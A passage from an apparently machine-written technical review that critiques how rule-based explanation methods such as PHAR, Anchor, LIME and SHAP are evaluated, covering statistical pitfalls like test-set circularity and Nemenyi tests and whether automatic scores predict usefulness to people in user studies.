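| Best | 0.85 → 0.97* | 0.17 → 0.11* | 0.87 → 1.00* | 23.6 → 27.5* |
| Union | 0.85 → 0.94* | 0.17 → 0.06* | 0.87 → 1.00* | 23.6 → 42.6* |
| Weighted | 0.85 → 0.88* | 0.17 → 0.17 | 0.90 → 0.90 | 23.6 → 23.9 |
| Lasso | 0.84 → 0.88* | 0.18 → 0.17 | 0.90 → 0.93* | 10.7 → 5.1* |
| Intersection | 0.85 → 0.83* | 0.17 → 0.16 | 0.90 → 0.70* | 23.6 → 6.1* |
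| Lasso global | 0.85 → 0.68* | 0.19 → 0.34* | 0.92 → 0.53* | 9.3 → 1.0* |

### Where the text and the tables disagree

In the PHAR paper's tables, Best, Lasso, Union and Weighted all raised confidence. Best, Lasso and Union also raised the explained ratio, but Weighted had no significant effect on it (p = 0.50). None of the four raised coverage, which fell by about a third for Best and by almost two thirds for Union, and did not change significantly for Lasso or Weighted. The paper's text reports that all four methods consistently improved all three measures, but the tables support only seven of those twelve improvements.

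The drops in coverage are expected, since Union usually adds conditions and Best favors narrow rules. The gains in explained ratio for these two methods are also expected, because both accept a rule from any explainer.

The text also reports that most combinations of explainers improved coverage. But on the ten shared datasets, all four combinations had significantly lower coverage than Anchor, with medians between 0.12 and 0.19 compared with Anchor's 0.26.

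Mozolewski and colleagues also credit Lasso, Weighted and Best with consistent improvements on three composite scores: M, confidence times explained ratio, and the product of all three averages. But Best clearly improved only confidence times explained ratio, from 0.71 to 0.96. Its M hardly changed (p = 0.55), and its median for the product of all three fell from 0.113 to 0.100, though not significantly. Weighted is the only fusion method with a higher median and a significant difference on all three composites, but its gains were small.

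Lasso has the most attractive results in the table. It raised confidence and halved the length of the rules without a significant loss of coverage. Its gain in explained ratio is less widespread than it appears from the medians, because the test for that measure included only 25 of the 43 datasets. The test software probably left out the other 18 because their ratio did not change. Demšar advises splitting the ranks of such ties evenly between the two methods, because a tie is evidence that they perform equally well.

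### Medians that mix different methods

A second set of medians in the PHAR paper is easier to misread. These medians summarize each explainer "regardless of fusion method", so SHAP has 108 values, four for each of its 27 datasets: one for the original rules and one each for the versions processed by Lasso, Lasso global and Weighted. The median confidence of 94% that Mozolewski's slides give for rules derived from SHAP comes from this pool, in which only a quarter of the values describe SHAP's original rules.

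Pooling can reverse which method appears to have shorter rules. According to the slides, the pooled median is 4.5 features per rule for SHAP and 5.4 for LIME. For the original rules on the 27 shared datasets, the median is 21.0 for SHAP and 9.5 for LIME (p = 0.048). These figures are medians of each dataset's median rule length, so they differ from the averages in the table of explainers. The two pools cover almost the same datasets, so the reversal must come mainly from the fused rules.

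The pooled medians for fusion methods also give some datasets more weight. A dataset with all three explainers has four combinations (three pairs and one trio). The ten such datasets contribute 40 of the 57 values for Best, and the other 17 datasets contribute one each, so the pooled median for Best mostly reflects those ten datasets.

### Selecting and scoring by the same number

Best has the highest median confidence in the table, 0.97, partly because it picks the rule with the highest confidence on the test set, and the experiment then reports confidence on the same test set. When several explainers give rules for a case, the chosen rule can't score lower than the others. Best scored at least as high as the original rules on all 27 datasets, but this is weak evidence that its rules are better.

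An example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a case has three rules, the model agrees with each on 85% of all matching cases, and each matches ten test cases. By chance, one rule might get 8 agreements, another 9 and another 10. If the three results are independent, the highest confidence will average 0.94, even though no rule is better than the others. On new cases, the chosen rule's confidence would average 0.85. In practice the rules for a case share some matching cases, so the inflation would usually be smaller.

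Weighted can have a milder form of this problem, since its weights can also come from the rules' confidence. Like PHAR, XMA (the method in *Unified Time Series Explanations via Amortized Optimization and Instance-level Multi-Expert Knowledge Distillation*) selects by score. For each case, it picks the attributions with the highest combined score for faithfulness and robustness. Evaluating XMA with that score on the same cases would create the same problem.

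The choice of settings also introduces circularity, because PHAR keeps the settings with the highest average M on the test set. The search covers thresholds from the 50th to the 99th percentile and sampling widths that vary by a factor of 100. Mozolewski and colleagues describe the test set as unseen during training, and the network was not trained on it, but this search used it to select the settings.

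The search helps LIME and SHAP more than Anchor, which doesn't need the conversion. Anchor still had the highest M on the ten shared datasets (0.169, against 0.050 for LIME and 0.069 for SHAP), and its lead is more convincing because the tuning favored the other two methods. The search affects the comparison between SHAP and LIME less, because both went through the same one.

### Separate data for extracting and testing rules

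A later project by the same group avoids both kinds of circularity. Mozolewski's slides from March 2026 describe Open-Box, which combines the rules for individual cases into one classifier. If several rules match a new case and disagree, Open-Box applies a fixed policy, such as following the rule with the highest confidence or taking a vote. The researchers used 60% of each dataset to train the model, 30% to extract the rules and 10% to test them.

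On the test data, a rule's score no longer includes the case the rule was built to explain, and a rule that Open-Box selects because of a lucky score has no advantage.

On 37 datasets from OpenML, a public repository, the combined rules matched 99% of the test cases and had an accuracy of 90% on those cases. The 99% is joint coverage, so it isn't comparable with PHAR's average coverage. The accuracy was probably measured against the true labels, since the slides report the accuracy of models and rules side by side. If so, it isn't comparable with PHAR's confidence either.

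The slides also describe a test on coal mine data with nine classes. The table shows the accuracy of the model, rules written by experts, and several sets of extracted rules.

| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| LightGBM, the original model | 88.4% |
| Open-Box, using LIME | 88.0% |
| LUX rules | 87.8% |
| PHAR rules | 83.3% |
| Anchor rules | 82.7% |
| EXPLAN rules | 51.1% |
| LORE rules | 48.5% |
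| Experts' rules | 61.5% |

Open-Box almost matched the original model, and PHAR and Anchor were nearly equal. These results suggest that rules for individual cases can work well on new data when something resolves conflicts between them. They don't measure how much the scores in the 43-dataset experiment were inflated, because the group did not repeat that experiment with separate test data. Doing so would be difficult for the smallest datasets. For example, a tenth of ECG200 is only 20 recordings, and a rule that applies to 2% of heartbeats would often match none of them.

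### Ranking many methods at once

The Wilcoxon test compares two methods. For larger groups, Mozolewski and colleagues used the Friedman test, which ranks all the methods on each dataset and tests whether their average ranks differ more than expected by chance. For the fusion methods, it gave p < 0.001 on every score. This result shows only that at least some of the methods differ, which is unsurprising in a group that includes both Union, with a median of 43 features per rule, and Lasso global, with one.

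The Nemenyi test then looks for the pairs that differ. Two methods differ significantly if the gap between their average ranks is at least

> CD = q · √(k(k + 1) / (6N))

where k is the number of methods, N is the number of datasets, and q is a constant that grows with k. CD stands for critical difference. Demšar introduced diagrams that place the methods along a line by average rank and connect those that don't differ significantly, and the PHAR paper uses them for its main results.

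The Nemenyi test often misses differences. In one of Demšar's examples, four versions of a program that builds decision trees had average ranks between 1.96 and 3.14 on 14 datasets. The Friedman test found a significant difference among them, but the Nemenyi test found none between any two versions, because the critical difference of 1.25 was larger than the gap between the best and the worst.

A more basic objection is that the test's result for two methods, like their average ranks, depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, demonstrate this with two classifiers, A and B, on 20 datasets. A has an accuracy of 80% on ten datasets and 50% on the other ten, and B has the reverse. A test of these two alone gives p = 1, but adding three other classifiers makes the difference between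 A and B significant. The three all rank between A and B on the datasets where B leads, so B's lead of 30 percentage points puts it four places ahead, while none ranks between them where A leads, so the same lead puts A only one place ahead.

The objection applies directly to PHAR's comparison of explainers, which includes Anchor, LIME, SHAP and their four combinations. On the ten shared datasets, two of the combinations have a median M between Anchor's and SHAP's. Suppose the order of the medians holds on every dataset:

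| Methods compared | Anchor's rank | SHAP's rank | Gap | Critical difference | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three explainers | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.05 | No |
| Three explainers and four combinations | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2.85 | Yes |

Anchor's and SHAP's scores do not change between the two rows. The Wilcoxon test uses only those scores, so it would give p = 0.002 in both cases.

Benavoli and colleagues warn about a similar effect when researchers include weaker variations of their own new method in a comparison. They also show that adding methods can hide a real difference. In a simulation with 20 datasets, a count of wins and losses detected the difference between two methods 94% of the time. With three much better methods added to the comparison, the Nemenyi test detected it less than 5% of the time. The extra methods did not change the gap in average rank between the original two, but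 they more than doubled the gap needed for significance.

The labels in the published tables of Nemenyi results for PHAR's fusion methods also appear to be mixed up. In the table for M, Best differs significantly from all six other entries, while Union differs only from Best. But Best's median M, 0.056, is in the middle of the group, and Union's, 0.017, is by far the lowest. In the table for the number of features, the original rules don't differ significantly from Lasso's (p = 0.90), although Lasso's rules are significantly shorter in the Wilcoxon test (p < 0.001). The p-values fit the medians much better if Best and Union trade places and the labels for the original rules, Intersection and Weighted also move. Until someone checks these tables against the code, the Wilcoxon results are safer to cite.

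Benavoli and colleagues recommend comparing pairs of methods with the Wilcoxon test and correcting for the number of comparisons. The PHAR paper reports 120 Wilcoxon tests and mentions no correction. Even if no real differences existed, about six of these tests would be expected to give p-values below 0.05 by chance. The tests also treat the datasets as independent, but four of the 43 are versions of GunPoint, a dataset of hand movements.

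The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance limit by the number of tests. For the 24 comparisons between the original explainers, the limit becomes 0.05/24, or about 0.002. SHAP still scores significantly higher than LIME on confidence and on the product of confidence and explained ratio. Anchor's higher M and shorter rules are no longer significant, with p-values between 0.004 and 0.014. But with ten datasets the smallest possible p-value is about 0.002, so Anchor's results could have stayed significant only if it had beaten the other explainer on all ten.

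## Whether the scores predict usefulness to people

The results on the 43 datasets didn't require anyone to read the rules, so they don't show whether rules with higher scores help people more, which is the question this line of research started from.

### From human quantities to computed ones

In the 2016 paper that preceded Anchor, Ribeiro and colleagues first described coverage and precision in terms of people's predictions of the model's behavior. If a person sees 20 cases, makes a prediction for 12 and gets 9 right, human coverage is 60% and human precision is 75%. The paper also described a third quantity, effort, as the work of understanding an explanation or applying it to new cases.

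When the same paper turned to computed precision, it also let the number of conditions in the rule stand in for effort. The program looked for the rule c that solves

> minimize |c| subject to precision(c) ≥ 1 − ε

where |c| is the number of conditions and ε is the tolerated share of exceptions. Coverage doesn't appear in the formula, because shorter rules tend to match more cases anyway. The 2018 version of Anchor maximizes computed coverage instead of minimizing length.

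The computed scores equal the human ones only if readers use a rule exactly when its conditions hold and always follow it in those cases. Ribeiro and colleagues expected people who read anchors to do this. For LIME, they wrote that nobody could know this without human experiments.

### The 2018 Anchor study

Ribeiro and colleagues ran such an experiment with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. Two tasks used tabular data. One model predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the other predicted whether a released prisoner would be arrested again. Each student looked at 10 predictions without explanations and then tried to predict the model's output for 10 random test cases. They predicted 10 more after seeing one explanation and another 10 after seeing a second. Students who saw LIME explanations for one dataset saw Anchor explanations for the other.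 In the remaining tasks, the model answered questions about a photo, and students predicted its answers to 20 questions before and after seeing explanations. LIME's explanations had at most five terms, and Anchor's rules had between one and five conditions.

The students had to choose "I don't know" unless they were very confident. In the table, human coverage is the share of cases they answered, and human precision is the share of those answers that were right. The fifth column is the product of the two, which is roughly the share of all cases that students predicted correctly.

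| Task | Explanations seen | Human precision | Human coverage | Right answers, all cases | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | None | 54.8% | 79.6% | 44% | 29.8 |
| Income | 1 LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 61% | 28.5 |
| Income | 1 Anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 43% | 13.0 |
| Income | 2 LIME | 89.9% | 78.5% | 71% | 37.8 |
| Income | 2 Anchor | 87.4% | 62.3% | 54% | 10.5 |
| Reoffending | None | 83.1% | 63.5% | 53% | 35.7 |
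| Reoffending | 1 LIME | 98.1% | 55.4% | 54% | 24.6 |
| Reoffending | 1 Anchor | 97.8% | 24.6% | 24% | 14.4 |
| Reoffending | 2 LIME | 72.9% | 63.1% | 46% | 24.4 |
| Reoffending | 2 Anchor | 95.8% | 45.4% | 43% | 19.2 |
| First photo | None | 61.5% | 39.8% | 24% | 18.7 |
| First photo | 1 LIME | 57.5% | 71.5% | 41% | 8.6 |
| First photo | 1 Anchor | 93.0% | 31.9% | 30% | 5.4 |
| Second photo | None | 68.4% | 30.8% | 21% | 13.9 |
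| Second photo | 1 LIME | 76.3% | 54.2% | 41% | 11.1 |
| Second photo | 1 Anchor | 98.9% | 27.3% | 27% | 3.7 |

Human precision with Anchor was at least 93% in five of the six conditions. With LIME it ranged from 57.5% to 98.1%, and for the first photo it was lower than without any explanation. Students were also faster with Anchor every time. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred Anchor and 24 thought it would make them more precise. The other two expected to be more precise with LIME but did better with Anchor.

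Anchor looks worse in the fifth column. Students with LIME predicted more cases correctly in all six comparisons because they answered more often, but they also made more mistakes. After one explanation, students with LIME were wrong about 28% of all income cases, and students with Anchor were wrong about none. On the reoffending data, one Anchor rule cut wrong answers from about 11% of cases to under 1%, but it also cut right answers from 53% to 24%. That is worthwhile only if a wrong prediction does serious harm. Comparing the number of right answers is a little unfair to Anchor, because the instructions rewarded caution instead.

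The paper also simulated readers by having a program apply each explanation to the test data, so the computed scores can be compared with the students' scores. For Anchor, simulated precision on the two tabular datasets was 93% to 96%, and students with one rule reached 98% to 100%. For LIME, simulating a reader who applies the weights to every case gave about 80% on income and 66% to 77% on reoffending. The students scored 68% on income and 98% on reoffending, so the simulation ranked the two datasets in the wrong order.

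Computed coverage was further off and a poor guide to how many predictions people would make. An average anchor matched 8% to 11% of income cases and 1% to 7% of reoffending cases, depending on the model, but students who had seen a single anchor made predictions for 43% of the income cases and 25% of the reoffending cases. They may have relied on the predictions they had already seen, or the anchors they saw may have been broader than average.

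The study is also limited because the group was small and had technical training. The round without explanations always came first, so some of the later improvement may come from practice, although this affects LIME and Anchor equally.

### Making people answer every question

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) raised more specific objections to the Anchor study. Participants could score well by guessing the true label, since a fairly accurate model usually predicts it. Letting participants abstain favored very narrow explanations. The study also had no comparison in which people saw the same examples again without explanations.

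Their own experiment used 32 undergraduates, who gave 2,166 answers about a model of movie reviews and a model of income. The models were right in half the cases, and students had to answer every question. In the first type of test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the output for the same new cases again. In the second type, they saw a case with the model's prediction and predicted its output for an altered version of the case, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

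Besides LIME and Anchor, the experiment tested a prototype method, which shows a similar training example, and a decision boundary method, which shows edits that reverse the prediction. It also tested a combination of all four. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the 95% margin of error. The last two columns group the same answers by type of test. Average accuracy without explanations was 63% on reviews and 71% on income.

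| Explainer | Reviews | Income | New cases | Altered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Combination | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

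Only two of the 20 changes are statistically significant, LIME on income (p = 0.014) and the prototype method on altered cases (p = 0.032), and one would be expected by chance. The margins of error are wide enough that useful effects could have been missed, and LIME's lead over Anchor on income could easily be noise. Still, Anchor selects its rules for high precision, and this did not lead to a clear gain when people had to answer every question.

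In one test item, the model called "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and Anchor's rule had one condition, the word "bittersweet". The altered sentence began "A teary film", so the rule no longer applied, and the students could not use it to predict that the model would call the new sentence negative. Confidence describes only the cases that match a rule, so it doesn't measure how well the rule helps people predict what happens when a condition is no longer met.

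Students' ratings of the explanations were no better at predicting usefulness. They rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the reasons for a prediction. On reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so there may be no relation.

### Heat maps and human accuracy

Two studies from 2021 compared automatic scores with human performance. Both used images and heat maps, so their findings apply to confidence and coverage only by analogy.

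In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) had 320 lay users decide whether an image classifier's label was right. Everyone saw the image, the label and the model's probability for it. Some also saw a heat map from Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, two methods that highlight the regions behind a prediction. Others saw the three most similar training images with the predicted label. Another group saw a heat map from a program that marks the most eye-catching object without using the classifier. The researchers had subtly altered some of the images to fool the model.

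| Shown in addition to the label and probability | Everyday images | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On everyday images, people's accuracy did not differ significantly between the heat maps that explained the classifier and the one made without using it. On dog breeds, people were significantly less accurate with either Extremal Perturbation or the similar images than with no explanation.

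Nguyen and colleagues then correlated users' accuracy with three common scores that measure how well a heat map lines up with a box a person drew around the object. For Grad-CAM on everyday images, the correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22. In all other cases, they were between −0.12 and 0.07. This is evidence against plausibility scores in particular, because the box shows where a person would look, not what the model used. The correlations also cover only images the model classified correctly, so they don't show whether better-placed heat maps help people catch the model's mistakes.

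Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested a faithfulness score. They recruited 1,150 people online for three tasks, each with two classes. In the first, the model told huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, it sorted leaves from two plant families that non-experts can't easily tell apart. The third used photos of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which the model had misclassified. Participants studied five images with the model's predictions and, in most groups, heat maps, then predicted the model's output for seven new images without heat maps. They did this three times. The usefulness of an explainer is

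> accuracy of people trained with its heat maps / accuracy of people trained without heat maps

combined over the three rounds, so 1 means no benefit. The control heat map marked whatever stands out in the image, without using the model.

| Heat map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
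| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM was the most useful method for spotting the background bias, raising accuracy in the last round from 63% to 84%. Saliency barely helped with that bias but was among the best methods on leaves, and no method helped on foxes.

Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness with Deletion, a test that removes pixels in order of importance. They found a weak and possibly negative relation between Deletion scores and usefulness. On the two tasks where heat maps helped, some of the highest-scoring methods were among the least useful. The comparison covered only six explainers and three tasks, and Deletion rankings can change with the color that replaces the removed pixels. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using Deletion to predict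 usefulness than against using faithfulness in general.

The visual similarity between the highlighted regions of the two classes was a better predictor. If a heat map marks the ears of both kinds of fox, the viewer learns where to look but not how the ears differ. PHAR's rules may have an advantage because a condition such as "between 0.7 and 2.0 at step 3" gives both the place and the value, although the value may not mean anything to the reader.

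### Explanations written by language models

Research on language models uses a measure closely related to human precision. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model's explanation of one answer lets people predict its answers to related questions, a property they call counterfactual simulatability. For example, GPT-4 said that a BLT is hard to get in Casablanca because pork is uncommon in Muslim-majority countries. A reader would expect it to say the same about pork belly, but it said pork belly is not hard to find.

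To score an explanation, they had language models write related questions and removed those for which the explanation implies no answer. Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the reader's expectation matches the model's answer. If ten questions lead to six clear expectations and the model meets five of them, precision is 5/6, or 83%. The second score is

> generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of the remaining questions

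Generality resembles coverage, but it measures the variety of cases rather than their number. An explanation that answered a hundred nearly identical questions about pork would have low generality. PHAR's coverage ignores variety, so a rule that matches 40 near-copies of one heartbeat gets the same score as a rule that matches 40 different heartbeats.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give about 50%. Explanations the models wrote before answering were not much better than those written afterward. Precision did not correlate with how factually correct and coherent people found an explanation, so training models to write explanations people approve of may not make the models more predictable. As a check on the method, Chen and colleagues forced a model to justify answers it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

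The scores depend on what readers think an explanation implies, and annotators disagreed about this. Their agreement was 0.50 for the yes-or-no questions and 0.27 for a task about which of two replies people prefer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends the idea to tasks with open-ended output. A reader can't predict a whole text word for word, so the method treats the reader's expectation as a set of possible outputs. Precision is the share of cases in which the model's text belongs to that set. In practice, the method checks whether the text contains the pieces of information that the explanation led the reader to expect. Vague expectations are easier to meet, so the definition counts a case only if the explanation greatly narrows the possible outputs. ExSum's sharpness score addresses the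 same problem.

In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) tested how useful explanations are to language models. They added explanations to the worked examples in a prompt and measured whether four models then solved more problems from six benchmarks. Choosing a model's own explanations by their faithfulness scores brought small gains on average and made some results worse. Two faithfulness scores often led to different choices. Explanations may help language models for reasons that don't apply to people, but these results don't support the idea that a higher faithfulness score reliably means a more useful explanation.

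### What the averages leave out

Some of the gap between scores and usefulness is plain arithmetic. Suppose a reader recognizes every case that matches a rule and always follows the rule there. The gain in the reader's accuracy over all cases is then

> coverage × (confidence − the reader's accuracy on the matching cases without the rule)

How much a rule helps a reader depends partly on what the reader already knows, which can't be measured by counting cases in a test set. A rule with a coverage of 0.30 and a confidence of 0.95 raises the reader's overall accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points if they already predict 94% of the covered cases correctly. A rule with a coverage of 0.10 and a confidence of 0.85 raises it by 3.5 points if the reader was guessing at 50%. The second rule is more than ten times as useful, even though it scores lower on both measures. In the Anchor study, students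 without explanations were right in 83% of their confident predictions about reoffending but only 55% of those about income, so an equally good explanation could improve their predictions about reoffending much less.

Knowledge also affects whether people can use an explanation. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people did worse on dog breeds because most of them know everyday objects well but not breeds. A cardiologist may recognize the part of the heartbeat that a PHAR rule describes, where a layperson sees a list of time steps.

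The formula also leaves out the effort of applying a rule. A person makes two comparisons to confirm that a recording satisfies Anchor's rule for recording 21, the ECG200 heartbeat. The rule from SHAP takes 28, because each of its 14 conditions has two bounds, and the one from LIME takes 72. Rejecting a recording is quicker, since one broken condition is enough. PHAR's penalty treats all rules with up to ten conditions as equally easy, a threshold based partly on the limits of short-term memory. Those limits matter less when the rule is printed next to the signal than when people have to remember it, as in Hase and Bansal's first type of test, where some students found it hard to retain what they had learned.

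Shorter rules may not always be more useful either. Mozolewski and colleagues call Anchor's rule for recording 21 the most readable but less useful in visual analysis, because its two isolated limits convey little about the shape of the heartbeat. This is their own judgment, as they did not evaluate PHAR with domain experts. They list how a rule's complexity relates to how clear people find it as an open question.

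Presentation can matter as much as content. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi et al., 2025) cites a study in which people took 140% longer with graph explanations than with heat maps. Adding interactive highlighting to the graphs cut response times by 30% and raised accuracy by 30%. A score computed from the model and the rule would be the same for both displays.

The right explanation also depends on the task. A rule with high confidence helps someone predict the model's output, but it doesn't help a doctor decide whether that output is right. Nguyen and colleagues found that similar training images helped people with everyday objects, partly because the images shown for a wrong label clearly didn't match the photo. A rule without examples doesn't give people that contrast.

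Printing a high confidence could even do harm. PHAR's plots show each rule's confidence, which is 1.00 for both the LIME and SHAP rules for recording 21. A doctor could easily mistake this for the probability that the diagnosis is correct, although it rests on a single recording. None of the user studies above tested printed rule confidence, but their results give some reason to worry. When dog photos had been altered to fool the classifier, heat maps and similar images tended to make people accept the wrong label, and people did best when shown only the model's probability. Printing "the model agreed in 1 of 1 matching recordings" would be less misleading than printing 1.00.

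### Automatic scores as a first filter

Automatic scores are practical because people couldn't rescore the rules each time PHAR tries new settings. The scores can also show that some rules are useless for prediction. By the formula above, a rule cannot help if its confidence is no higher than the reader's accuracy without it, however short or well presented it is. An explainer that returns nothing for most cases can't help much either.

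A score need not predict usefulness as accurately to filter out bad rules as to rank good ones. The image studies suggest that picking the explainer with the highest score could mean rejecting the most useful one. Setting a low minimum score, with confidence corrected for small counts, reduces that risk. The explanations that pass can then go to people who do the actual task.

Lago and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration list four criteria for explanations in medical devices: consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. They want their framework to reduce the need for user studies. Their example, on breast lesions in synthetic mammograms, measures only the first three criteria. Sun also treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as complementary and argues that no single metric is enough.

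User tests can be cheap when lay people can do the task. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one explainer on one of their tasks at about $50. Cardiologists would cost far more, which is a reason to test only a few explainers with them.

Testing explanations on a language model may be a useful step between computing the scores and running a study with people. In Chen and colleagues' study, GPT-4's expectations agreed with people's about as well as people's agreed with each other (0.49 against 0.50 on the yes-or-no questions, and 0.30 against 0.27 on the preference task). GPT-3.5 did much worse, at 0.34 and 0.06, so a model needs to be checked against people before it replaces any of them. A model also can't show how long a cardiologist takes to apply a rule with 14 conditions, or whether she trusts the rule too much.
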